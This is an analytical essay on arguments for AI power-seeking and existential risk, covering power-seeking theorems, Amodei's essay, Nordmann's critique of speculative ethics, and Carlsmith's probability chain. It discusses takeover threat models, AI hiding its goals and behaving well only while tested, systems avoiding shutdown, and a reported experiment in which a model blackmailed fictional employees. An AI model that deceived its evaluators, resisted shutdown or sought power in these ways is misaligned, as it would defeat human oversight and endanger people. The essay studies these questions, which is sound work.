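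Thorstad also discusses a story by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI told to cure cancer quickly gives everyone tumors so that it can test drugs on them. He told GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give people tumors for this purpose. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

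This is a fair reply to stories in which a superintelligence misunderstands an order that any child would understand, but it is much weaker evidence about what a system would do. A model can know the right answer and fail to act on it, and Thorstad himself notes that a system with harmful goals would have a reason to hide them. People who worry about AI therefore need a story in which the system understands what its developers want but does something else. Häggström's paperclip maker is an example, but its goal is still an assumption.

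### What the theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to replace the stories with proofs. The best-known result is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021). As a toy example, suppose a robot can either switch itself off or go into a room and stay forever at one of three spots. It cares only about where it ends up, and its designers have given each of the four outcomes a different score. Across all the ways of shuffling those scores, being off scores highest a quarter of the time, and the robot's best plan is to stay on the other three quarters. If the room has 99 spots, it should stay on in 99% of cases. This is true even if the robot has no fear of death, because staying on makes more outcomes available than switching off.

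Turner and colleagues work with agents that collect rewards over time as they move between states. They define the power of a state s as

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward for being in s, V*(s, γ) is the total reward from s onwards if the agent follows the best plan, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for a more patient agent. E is the average over the rewards the agent might have. So a state has a lot of power if an agent starting there could do well under many different rewards.

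Turner and colleagues prove that if the possibilities open from one state include a relabeled copy of those open from another, then the first state has at least as much power as the second under most ways of shuffling the rewards. Under some further conditions, moving towards the larger set of possibilities also tends to be the best choice. Since a system that is off has no options, staying on is better under most shufflings. They also conjecture that very patient agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

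The first of Thorstad's three objections, which he calls "premise shifting", is that the theorems mainly concern avoiding shutdown. That matters once a system is already trying to take power and people want to stop it, but the theorems don't show that a system would try to take power. A system could keep its options open without taking anything from anyone, and the philosopher Dmitri Gallow has argued that disempowering people might even remove options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

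Another objection, about "threat durability", imagines that designers replace the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the system can enter but never leave. If the toy robot has 97 ways to count sheep and three spots in the room, 97% of shufflings favor counting sheep. Either designers could really make AI safe this way, in which case the danger is easy to remove, or a clever system would recognize that counting sheep forever is much like being off. The second answer is more believable, but it implies that counting states is not a good guide to what the system would do.

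The objection about "motivational inertness" is the most fundamental. An agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he could not easily have turned out that way. If blackmail and murder are added to the list, most shuffles would make him a criminal, but he is no more dangerous than before. The same may be true of an AI that has learned about morality from reasonably good training. The theorems support a forecast only if training selects goals roughly as a shuffle does, and they don't model training.

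On his website, TurnTrout, Turner calls the original result's focus on perfectly optimal agents "misleading as an alignment frame". He prefers *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which he wrote with Prasad Tadepalli. It replaces optimality with "retargetability", which roughly means that changing a setting, such as the goal, can redirect the agent to a different outcome. He says this extends the result to agents that settle for a good enough outcome and to some that learn by trial and error. This is an improvement, since no actual AI system is perfectly optimal. But the argument still relies on counting settings, so Thorstad can still ask which settings developers would end up with.

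Under the heading "Nothing from nothing", Thorstad agrees with Gallow that nobody can show that AI will seek power in a harmful way without substantive assumptions about the AI. He wants people to state their assumptions about how the system works, how well it learns values, and what its training is like. He also wants them to define power, because an AI that longed to help humanity would seek power in Turner's sense too. This demand for a mechanism is reasonable, and it targets the step that lacks one. But Thorstad has found fault with arguments for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit without showing that it is false. The same demand applies to reassurance, since "AI will learn decent values from its training" is also a substantive assumption.

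### How far can a general argument go?

The best formal reply to Thorstad appeared before his 2026 paper and answers an earlier version of it, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. He considers an agent whose goals are random, meaning we have no reason to expect it to favor one outcome over another. Tarsney proves that if one position lets this agent do everything another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose the position with more power. If the extra power extends its options in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose that position and will accept at least a small risk to get there. Survival usually counts as an increase in power, because an agent that stays alive can still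 choose to do nothing.

Most real choices open up some options and close off others. Tarsney proves that in such cases, the question of which choice gives more power may have no answer. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and must choose between two offers. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving a 1/3 chance of each of the others. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving a 1/6 chance of each of the others. An agent that is happy with all but one outcome should take the first offer, which guarantees a good result, while the second gives only a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that likes only one outcome should take the second, because 1/2 is better than 1/3. We can't predict which offer an agent will take without knowing something about its goals.

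Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence may predict little about AI systems in a world like the present one, where nobody can hope for near-absolute power. It predicts more about a system with a good chance of getting such power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal.

Simple arithmetic shows why this matters for Thorstad's bank robber. Suppose a system values a successful takeover at 1, a failed one at 0, and continued cooperation with people at c. If p is its chance of success, and it has no objection to takeover as such, it does better by trying whenever

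p > c.

If a successful takeover is worth 1 to a system and a failed one is worth 0, a system that expects 0.6 from cooperation should not try to take over unless its chance of success is above 60%. A system with a 99% chance should try unless cooperation gives it nearly everything it wants. So whether a system has a motive to take over depends partly on its ability to succeed. One reason so few people try to take over the world is that they would fail. Thorstad says most people would find the prospect unappealing anyway, and he is probably right. But that is because of their values, and the dispute is about whether an AI would share them.

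Catastrophic Goal Pursuit may also be stronger than the argument requires. Thorstad's version concerns what "a wide range" of agents would do, but a single system might be enough. If developers train 100 systems independently and each has a 1% chance of seeking power regardless of the consequences, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real systems are not independent, since companies use similar methods, and the other systems might help to stop any that seek power this way. Still, a low probability for a typical system doesn't guarantee a low probability that at least one will do so.

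These replies narrow the gap considerably. If a system can plan, has lasting goals, doesn't mind disempowering people and has a good chance of success, we need no further mechanism to explain why it would try to disempower them. Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* sorts the requirements similarly, into the ability to plan, the content of the system's motives, and incentives that favor a takeover. But Tarsney offers no argument that the goals of real AI systems would be close to random, and says they might predictably be harmless. Whether they are depends on training, which his proofs don't cover.

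### Amodei's country of geniuses

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks readers to suppose that a country of 50 million people appears in about 2027. Each of them is much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and can think and act ten times as fast as anyone else. He asks what the national security adviser of a major state would worry about. Amodei would worry that the country might be hostile, that criminals or a dictator might use it, that it might put people out of work, and that the world might change too fast to remain stable. He thinks it would be absurd to see nothing to worry about.

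Amodei's antecedent, a country of geniuses, already includes most of the means to take over the world. He says that the country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to, because it could control existing robots, design new ones or pay people to act for it. Supposing a whole country also avoids one of Grace's objections. She argues that people owe their power mostly to sharing knowledge and working together, so a genius alone in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann's help. This is a good reason to doubt that one system slightly smarter than any person could outdo a whole society, but Amodei is imagining a society. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Grace also points out that power depends on what other people allow, and that applies even to a country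 of geniuses.

For Amodei, the main question is whether the geniuses would choose to take over. He rejects both the view that they couldn't, because AI only does what people train it to do, and the view that they inevitably would. As he describes it, the usual argument for the second view is that developers train a system on many tasks, gaining power helps with many of them, and so the system learns to seek power in general and eventually seeks it in the real world. This is closer to what Thorstad wants than a count of shuffled rewards, because it gives a reason why training would favor one kind of goal.

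Amodei objects to treating "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" as "definitive proof". In his experience, people who don't build AI systems greatly underestimate how often neat stories about those systems turn out to be wrong. He thinks one of the argument's most important hidden assumptions is that an AI will pursue a single narrow goal by whatever means work best. Anthropic's researchers have found instead that models pick up many humanlike characters, or "personas", from the text they learn from, and later training seems mostly to select among these. This training can also teach a model how to do a task, so the model doesn't have to work out its methods from the goal alone.

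He then defends a more moderate version, in which AI systems develop many strange behaviors for many reasons. Some of these behaviors will be coherent and persistent, some will be destructive, and more capable systems could endanger everyone instead of just a few people. "We don't need a specific narrow story for how it happens," he writes. It is enough that the combination of intelligence, agency, coherence and poor control is plausible and dangerous.

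He does offer some possible routes. A model might learn to rebel from science fiction. It might decide that humanity deserves to die for eating animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game in which it must defeat everyone else. It might develop something like a violent or paranoid personality, or enjoy power, as some people do. Few of these routes depend on instrumental convergence, so Thorstad's case against the theorems doesn't apply to most of them. They also don't require most AI systems to go wrong.

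### Does the weaker version escape his own objection?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, says in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei misrepresents the people he criticizes. Mowshowitz calls the assumption of a single narrow goal a strawman and quotes Yudkowsky, who says the paperclip example has one goal only because that is simpler to explain. According to Yudkowsky, a superintelligence pursuing both paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, would be just as dangerous. He is right that the number of goals makes no difference by itself, but what the goals are does matter. If one of the hundred is that people stay in charge, and it has enough weight, the result could be very different.

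Mowshowitz also denies that the system must care only about results. He thinks a system that tried to be virtuous would also decide to become more powerful, and that a sufficiently advanced AI would "get over" its psychological complexity and act in whatever way was best for its goals. As evidence, he says that people do something similar when they become very good at a particular activity. But an excellent surgeon can still have scruples. The argument needs a mechanism by which more capability would remove habits that training put there.

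Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz cites, puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at around 40%. He complains that Amodei relies too much on evidence about present models. If AI systems take over AI research, they might soon produce systems far beyond any human, perhaps built by quite different methods, and those systems would probably be much better at pursuing distant goals. This is a serious objection to the comfort Amodei takes from messy personas. It also makes it harder to argue from the strange behavior of present models that later ones will be dangerous.

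Amodei's objection to the pessimists applies only partly to his own moderate version of the argument. He complained that they treat a vague argument as proof, whereas he claims only that there is a real risk, and a vague argument can support a modest conclusion. Mowshowitz even calls that conclusion "extremely modest and obvious". But Amodei's "intelligence, agency, coherence, and poor controllability" is hardly less abstract than "high-level incentives". He says that *some* strange behaviors will persist and *some* will be destructive, without saying how many, or how often one would grow into a threat to everyone. Someone who thinks the chance of such a threat is one in three and someone who thinks it is one in ten thousand could both accept every sentence of the argument. Amodei calls the probability "measurable", but he hasn't shown that it is.

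He does have evidence for one part, since an Anthropic model blackmailed fictional employees in an experiment. He also gives reasons why people might fail to catch something worse. A model may recognize a test and behave well until it is over. Other AI systems may not keep a bad one in check, because companies train them in similar ways and they could all go wrong together. Once a system becomes more capable than people, it has many more ways to hide what it is doing. Researchers can examine these causal steps, which makes his version stronger than one that only says things could go wrong.

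Amodei leaves out the step that Thorstad asked about, from a system with some bad behavior to one that would disempower humanity. But one of the precautions he lists, interpretability research, is a way to investigate it. Researchers in this field study the calculations inside a model, and Amodei hopes this will let them work out what the model would do in situations that nobody can safely test. He compares this to opening a watch that still keeps good time and finding the part that will break next month.

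## Does the "if" get forgotten?

After several pages about what Amodei's country of geniuses might do, a reader can easily forget that the country was only a supposition. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, called this kind of slip "foreshortening the conditional". A writer starts with something that might happen, moves to a consequence that seems to need attention now, and by the end of the sentence treats the possibility as inevitable.

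Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science in Darmstadt, was writing about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. Its promoters hoped for thought-controlled machines, abundance for everyone and bodies that never age, and ethicists had begun to debate who should have access to these things. Nordmann criticized both the enthusiasts and the alarmed because he thought they made such futures more credible by arguing about them.

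### How a conditional becomes an accusation

Nordmann's clearest example is immortality. If people could ever stop aging, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment from someone amounted to murder. He accepts this conditional as true and legitimate. In the foreshortened version, anyone today who doubts that research can deliver immortality within a relevant time is "complicit with murder". The blame has moved from people who withhold a working treatment to people who doubt there will be one.

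When the "if" is unlikely, the accusation is a large exaggeration. Suppose a research program would save a million lives if it succeeded, but has only a one in 10,000 chance of success. On average it saves 100 lives. That may be a good reason to fund it, but a critic who would rather spend the money on vaccines is not giving up a million lives.

Nordmann doesn't name anyone who makes the accusation in this form. He comes closest when he quotes Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner for research on aging, who sees no difference between preventing a death through medicine and preventing it by defeating aging. So the example illustrates the slip well but is poor evidence of how often people make it.

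Growth curves offer another way to lose the "if". Nordmann quotes draft notes from a 2006 workshop on devices that let paralyzed people spell words on a computer by concentrating. The speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40, or about five letters. At a similar rate of progress, according to the notes, the devices might match natural speech by 2020. But "a similar rate" is ambiguous. If the speed rose by the same amount each year, it would reach only 173 bits a minute in 2020, or about 22 letters. If it kept growing twentyfold every four years, it would reach

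40 × 20^3.5 ≈ 1.4 million bits a minute,

or nearly 180,000 letters. Natural speech is far from both figures, so two measurements could hardly support the date.

### Nordmann's three charges

Nordmann calls this way of arguing a sleight of hand, because it looks like tough-minded foresight but depends on believing the premise without evidence. One of his targets is Bostrom, who wrote in 2006 that it seemed at least as unwarranted to assume that AI is impossible or thousands of years away as to assume the opposite, and that people should therefore consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann compares this to a creationist who demands equal treatment because biologists can't offer absolute proof. He is right that ignorance doesn't make two possibilities equally likely. But Bostrom asked people only to consider the possibility, and a possibility can be worth considering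 at much less than even odds.

Nordmann also charges that speculation wastes ethical attention, which he considers scarce. While ethicists discussed machines that might one day read thoughts, doctors were already treating tremors and depression by stimulating patients' brains with electrodes. The stimulation could change a patient's mood at the flick of a switch, and Nordmann thought it needed the ethicists' attention more.

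His remaining charge is that questions about radically enhanced humans are unintelligible. People can imagine playing the piano better because they know what practice does. But he sees no standpoint from which to judge whether humanity would be better off if more people were like Gandhi or Martin Luther King, and he wonders whether a crowd of them would start fighting. This charge hardly affects the argument that AI could kill everyone, since people understand well enough what dying means. It applies better to debates about whether people would flourish under a benevolent superintelligence, because those people might want very different things than we do.

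### What physics allows and what people can build

Nordmann complains that writers about future technology confuse physical possibility with technical possibility. Something is physically possible if it doesn't contradict the laws of nature, and technically possible if humans can build it.

Suppose a chatbot worked by storing a sensible reply to every possible message. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, strings of 30 words. Astronomers estimate that the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could ever store the replies. Governments therefore don't need to regulate such a chatbot, though philosophers can still use it to ask what understanding is.

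A physical argument can therefore leave most of the "if" open. Yudkowsky's comparison of neurons with transistors, for instance, doesn't establish whether anyone can build a much faster mind, or how soon. Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics*, a physicist's blog post about meeting Nordmann, lists some of Nordmann's practical suggestions. He wanted scientists to have the courage to say in public which physically possible things are also feasible, and he wanted an academy report on whether molecular manufacturing could work at all. He said that, as a citizen, he was "overtaxed" if he had to prepare for everything that physics permits.

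### Why nobody plans for life underwater

Nordmann considers the claim that the Netherlands will be submerged within a few decades if current warming trends continue. This has the same form as the claims he attacks, but he says people handled it better. They asked whether the trend was real, whether it would continue, and whether anyone could stop it, instead of working out an ethics for life underwater. Foreshortening skips these questions, which are about the present conditions that decide whether the "if" will come true.

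The contrast is a little too neat, since the Dutch also raise their dikes before they know exactly how far the sea will rise. Still, it suggests that a good debate about superintelligence would ask how fast AI systems are improving, what might slow them down, and how present training methods affect a system's goals. A debate about whether a superintelligence would keep humans as pets leaves these questions out. The "if" is also harder to assess for AI than for the climate, because superintelligence would need abilities that no system has yet shown.

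### Roache's reply

In 2008 the philosopher Rebecca Roache answered the charge about wasted attention. She set the other two aside because she didn't think they made a compelling case against speculation, even if they were right.

Her main argument is that an unlikely outcome can be worth preparing for if it would be bad enough. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis already works this way. A 1% chance that ten million people die amounts to 100,000 expected deaths, which is worse than the certain death of 1,000. If ethicists could discuss only likely developments, they would have to ignore the larger expected loss. Roache makes the same complaint about a version of precautionary reasoning limited to "credible" threats.

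She also argues that such a rule would leave scientists without guidance when they most need it. Someone deciding whether to begin a line of research has to think about where it might lead, and at that stage every answer is speculative. Filtering by likelihood would not be neutral either, since people's sense of how likely something is depends partly on whether they want it, whether it is familiar and whether they feel in control. Roache concludes that the question of what counts as speculation is a distraction, and that people should concentrate on whatever does the most good.

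She is right that "unlikely" is not enough to dismiss a danger. But her own method needs a probability, which is what speculation is least able to provide. If the disaster that kills ten million people has a one-in-a-million chance of happening instead of 1%, the expected deaths fall from 100,000 to 10. We can't tell where effort would do the most good until someone finds out which figure is closer, and Nordmann accuses speculative ethicists of skipping that work.

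### What early preparation costs

In *Mind the gap revisited* (2009), Nordmann and the technology scholar Arie Rip argued that working on an irrelevant concern takes people away from other problems. They said this was overlooked by those who thought it less harmful to raise an irrelevant concern than to be caught unprepared.

Suppose a government has one team of experts, who could either save 500 lives by working on a known hazard or prepare for the disaster that has a 1% chance of killing ten million people. That chance amounts to 100,000 expected deaths, so preparing would be the better choice only if it prevented more than 0.5% of them. A team that understands the danger might easily manage this, but one that has to guess how an unbuilt technology will work might achieve nothing, or make matters worse by preparing for the wrong thing. Much of the dispute with Roache is about how useful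 early work would be, and neither side offered a way to estimate it.

Nordmann and Rip accept that ethics always involves some speculation. They ask for "reality checks" on promises and fears, because few people have an incentive to carry them out and hardly anyone is held to account for a bad prediction. For instance, forecasts of thought-reading brain implants depended on linguistics and brain science advancing as quickly as sensors, although those fields usually progress much more slowly. They also want ethicists to discuss particular devices, because antibacterial surfaces and smaller computer chips raise different questions even if both count as nanotechnology.

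### How can anyone check a promise about the future?

In *Assessing Expectations*, Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink (2011) argued that this kind of reality check was too narrow. Nobody can check a prediction against a reality that doesn't exist yet, and a prediction usually involves more than technical feasibility. They discuss a chip meant to let men test their fertility at home. Its developers claimed that it would work, that people would use it as intended, and that using it would be good.

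Each claim needs different evidence. Ethicists can visit the laboratory, where scientists admit doubts that they leave out of press releases. The researchers developing the chip didn't think it was accurate enough to replace the decisive laboratory tests. Doctors and patients can say how the chip would fit into actual treatment, such as how often a man would have to repeat the test. Lucivero and colleagues think that people often show too little imagination when they predict whether a technology would be good, because they judge the future by today's morals. Technology can change those morals, as the contraceptive pill changed what many people thought about sex.

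The same division works for warnings about AI. "AI agents will take over the power grid" implies that someone can build agents capable of running it and that grid operators would give them control. An engineer may be able to judge the first claim, but the operators know more about the second. Lucivero and colleagues define a plausible claim as one that makes sense to a particular audience. This is a weakness of the method, because a well-informed audience can be wrong, as the geologists who rejected continental drift were. They recommend comparing several audiences, which helps, but agreement among audiences doesn't establish how probable a claim is.

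Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation*, objects that Nordmann treats all thinking about the future as prediction. People also plan towards a chosen goal, explore several possible futures to see what they have overlooked, and examine why others promote a particular vision. A hospital can rehearse for a flood without predicting one. This is a fair correction, but people still need to judge how likely a future is when preparing for it means giving up something else. The hospital's directors, for example, need some idea of how likely a flood is if they are to close a ward to pay for flood barriers.

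De Jong (2025), in *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, also suggests that people should begin by studying the promises made about a new technology and who is making them, then turn to its detailed consequences as it matures. This avoids much guesswork about devices that may never work. But it gives little protection against a technology that does irreversible damage soon after it matures, leaving no later stage at which to study the consequences. De Jong recognizes part of this problem and accepts that a potentially vast impact may deserve serious attention even if it is unlikely.

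### The charge against AI warnings

The same complaints now appear in debates about AI. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asks how much of the philosophy and ethics of AI is really about "an imagined technology". In the fullest attempt to find out, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and applied Nordmann's phrase to the debate. Almost none of the papers discussed what a powerful AI would depend on, such as chips, data centers, investment and politics. Most treated AI as an independent agent whose abilities keep growing. Bareis and colleagues conclude that the dangers described in this literature are "wishful worries", meaning problems it would be nice to have instead of the ones people actually face, and that policymakers should not give them priority.

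The review is good evidence that academic authors neglected the "if", but much weaker evidence that the "if" is improbable, since people can argue badly for something true. The sample came from two academic databases in September 2024, so it leaves out the books, newsletters and company essays where much of the debate takes place. Bareis and colleagues also criticize authors for attaching probabilities and dates to catastrophe, because numbers create an air of objectivity. They often do, but an author who gives the "if" a probability has at least remembered that it is uncertain, and readers can dispute the figure. Bareis and colleagues give no probability, so a policymaker can't tell whether a "wishful worry" has one chance in ten of coming true or one in a million.

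Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives*, written for the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, also argue that superintelligence gets outsized attention while highly capable models already need urgent governance, though they say they take long-term risks seriously too. *The Ethics of AI Value Chains* (2023) goes further and supports disregarding speculative concerns in favor of present harms, arguing that the speculative concerns are extensions of problems people can already see. For instance, a superintelligence that hoarded resources would resemble a company that does so today. Limiting how much computing power one company can control might help with both. But a company needs living customers and staff, so someone who studied only companies could miss the danger of extinction.

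On the other side, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) defends informed speculation because by the time people were certain, it would probably be too late to intervene. It asks speculators to start from the best evidence about present systems, an approach Nordmann could accept more easily than a debate about immortality. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* shows that a sceptic can also accept the "if" while remembering that it is hypothetical. The essay grants "for the sake of argument" that superintelligence arrives, and names checkpoints on the way to extinction that would warn people when the risk was becoming more pressing.

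### When one of the "ifs" comes true

One of Nordmann's own examples allows a small test of his method. According to Nordmann, the futurologist Ian Pearson and many others proposed that if machine intelligence leads to ever greater machine agency, lawmakers should change criminal codes to hold machines responsible.

By 2026, AI agents were working for hours without supervision, and some had broken into another company's systems during a test. The news outlet Transformer, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), described the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that US lawmakers are circulating for comment. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people.

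So an antecedent that Nordmann listed beside immortality came true, at least in part, in under twenty years. Someone who used his paper to decide what to ignore would have wrongly ignored it. His paper also offers a better guide, which is to look at the visions behind research that people are already funding. By that standard, superintelligence is now a proper subject for ethics, because several of the richest AI companies openly say they are trying to build it.

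But Nordmann objected to reasoning as if machines would certainly act on their own. He didn't predict that they never would. A gambler who buys a house because he will be rich if his horse wins has made a mistake, even if the horse wins. Machine agency is also only one of Nordmann's examples. Another is an end to ageing, which hasn't happened.

The draft law also differs from the old proposal because it holds developers responsible instead of machines. The lawmakers who wrote it would have gotten little help from ethicists who had spent the years since 2007 working out how to punish a robot. But they would have gotten a great deal of help from ethicists who had asked who should pay when a machine does something its makers didn't intend, which supports Roache.

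The agents of 2026 also don't settle whether anyone will build superintelligence, which is the "if" in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They make superintelligence more believable than it was in 2007, but an agent that can work unsupervised for a day may still be far less capable than humanity as a whole. Treating such agents as proof that superintelligence is coming would be another case of foreshortening.

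### Three questions for any text

A reader can check an argument about a future technology, whether hopeful or fearful, by asking:

- Does the author state the antecedent?
- Does the author say how probable it is, at least roughly?
- Does that probability reappear in the conclusion?

Some conclusions don't need a probability because they keep the "if". The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is an example. A liability law is also conditional, since a developer pays only if a model does harm. But a treaty that stops research today gives up the benefits of that research even if nobody could have built superintelligence, so its supporters do have to say how likely it was that someone could.

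A columnist might write, "If companies build superintelligence within ten years, there is a 50% chance that it will kill everyone. A child who is five today therefore has an even chance of dying before she is sixteen." The columnist gives no probability for the condition, then treats it as certain in the conclusion. If the chance of superintelligence within ten years is 20%, the child's risk from it is 10%.

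A rival columnist replies that superintelligence is speculative, so parents have nothing to worry about. This also fails the test, because "speculative" could mean almost any probability. If it means 5%, and the rival accepts the 50% chance of disaster if superintelligence is built, the child's risk is 2.5%.

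## What does a chain of conditional probabilities show?

The child's 10% risk is the chance that companies build superintelligence within ten years multiplied by the chance that it kills everyone if they do. Anyone who wonders where the second number came from can break it into smaller steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply the results. Critics can then examine each estimate, but a careless writer can use the same method to make almost anything look improbable.

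### Multiplying along a chain

Rearranging the definition of conditional probability gives a rule for two events:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A)

Applying it again for each further event gives the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

and so on. The probability of each step assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

Suppose a traveler has to catch two trains in winter, and each train runs on 70% of days. If the causes of cancellation had nothing to do with each other, both trains would run on 49% of days. But the same snow usually stops both. On days when the first train runs, the second runs 95% of the time, so she completes her journey on

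0.70 × 0.95 = 66.5%

of days. People sometimes object that multiplying probabilities assumes the steps are independent. The chain rule makes no such assumption, because the 95% already includes the effect of the snow. But the traveler can't get the answer from the two 70% figures alone. As far as those go, both trains might run on as few as 40% of days or as many as 70%.

### Carlsmith's six premises

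Joseph Carlsmith built the best-known chain of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considered AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. He gave a probability to each of six premises about what will happen by 2070.

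| Premise | Probability, given the premises above it | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems. | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use. | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
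| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Thorstad restated the argument without the condition in the middle column, and said so. His version makes the premises easier to examine one at a time, but we can't multiply their probabilities, for the same reason that the traveler couldn't multiply her two 70% figures.

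Carlsmith gave reasons for most of his numbers. He put the third premise at 40% because a system only has to be safe in the situations it actually encounters, and he expected testing to expose many problems. A system could hide its aims during testing, but only if it cared about what happened after its release and nobody caught it. He put the fifth at 40% because a trillion dollars in damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is very far from the end of human power. These reasons are partly claims about mechanism. The third and fourth premises concern the motive, the fifth the means, and the sixth the harm.

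He would have added a percentage point or two for cases of power-seeking that didn't fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

To estimate how dangerous such systems would be if people could build them, a reader can leave out the first premise and multiply the other five probabilities, which gives about 8%. Companies now compete to sell AI agents, so a reader today might also treat the second premise as settled, which raises the figure to just under 10%. But the later probabilities may need to change too, because Carlsmith was counting on up to fifty years of progress in safety research, and researchers will have had less time if such systems arrive early.

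### Carlsmith's doubts about his own number

Carlsmith warned that people may treat the premises as less connected than they are, because they find it hard to imagine how much they would change their minds if the earlier premises came true. He also worried that if people are reluctant to call anything 95% likely, every extra premise lowers the final probability.

To check this, he wrote a version with three premises, whose probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20% also multiply to about 5%. The agreement is weak evidence, because he had grown used to the longer version and deliberately kept his numbers consistent.

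He regarded the product as a lower bound. A catastrophe doesn't require all six premises. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Participants in the workshop on his model noticed that the trillion-dollar stage isn't necessary either.

When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Fairly small differences in each premise can produce this range, since six premises at 46% each multiply to about 1% and six at 86% each multiply to about 40%. His best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He also noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

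Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, assigned his own probabilities to the premises without looking at Carlsmith's. He reports in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3%, which he later adjusted to about 4%. He called the difference from Carlsmith's 5% tiny compared with how uncertain they both were.

### Trump's six stages

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, he listed six stages Trump would have to survive, from an early free-for-all to an "endgame", and gave him at best an even chance at each. With even chances at every stage, the probability of surviving all six is about 1.6%.

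By late March 2016, Trump had survived four of the stages. An even chance at each of the last two would have given him a 25% chance of the nomination, but prediction markets, where people bet on events, put it at 75%. He went on to win. The win alone doesn't refute Silver's forecast, because things with a 2% chance sometimes happen, and Arbital accepts that a low figure may have been reasonable in August. The gap between 25% and 75% is better evidence of a mistake.

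An invented example shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose there are two kinds of candidate. Strong ones survive each stage 90% of the time and weak ones 30%. A forecaster thinks there is only a 10% chance that Trump is strong, so his chance of surviving the first stage is

(0.1 × 0.9) + (0.9 × 0.3) = 36%.

If the forecaster uses 36% for all six stages, the product is 0.2%. But each stage Trump survives is evidence that he is a strong candidate. The correct conditional probabilities are about 36%, 45%, 60%, 75%, 84% and 88%, and their product is 5.4%, roughly 25 times as high. After four stages, the forecaster should be 90% sure that Trump is strong and give him a 74% chance of surviving the last two, which is close to the market's figure.

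Yudkowsky calls this way of going wrong the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital describes several errors that contribute to it:

- People multiply the wrong probabilities. Even those who know they should assume the earlier stages have happened, as Silver surely did, change their minds less when they imagine a surprise than when they see one.
- They overlook other routes. Silver's last stage was a fight at the party convention, but Trump won enough delegates beforehand, so there was no fight.
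- They prefer moderate probabilities. The market's 75% implied something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention, and 90% would have sounded overconfident.
- They add stages if they want the answer to be low.

Favoring moderate probabilities distorts the final estimate more in a longer chain. Ten stages at 95% each multiply to about 60%, but ten at 70% each multiply to less than 3%.

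Silver's forecast also relied on a questionable theory. In an extract in Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015), he assumes that party leaders would go to great lengths to stop a candidate who was unreliable and unpopular with independents. Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* criticizes Silver's website for committing to the six stages, and says that Trump's nomination was close to inevitable by early February. Silver later wrote that "we basically got the Republican race wrong", as reported in Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*. A forecaster who trusted the same theory but made a single overall guess might have done no better, so the episode is only partial evidence against reasoning in stages.

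### Should people stop using chains?

Yudkowsky thinks so. In a passage that Arbital quotes, he calls reasoning in stages "a doomed methodology" and says he has never used it.

But the chain rule is a theorem, so if every stage is necessary and each conditional probability is right, the product is right too. The errors on Arbital's list all come from choosing the wrong stages or numbers, and people can make them without multiplying anything. A forecaster who just says Trump has a 2% chance of winning the nomination may also have overlooked a route to it, and readers can't tell which one because they have no stages to check.

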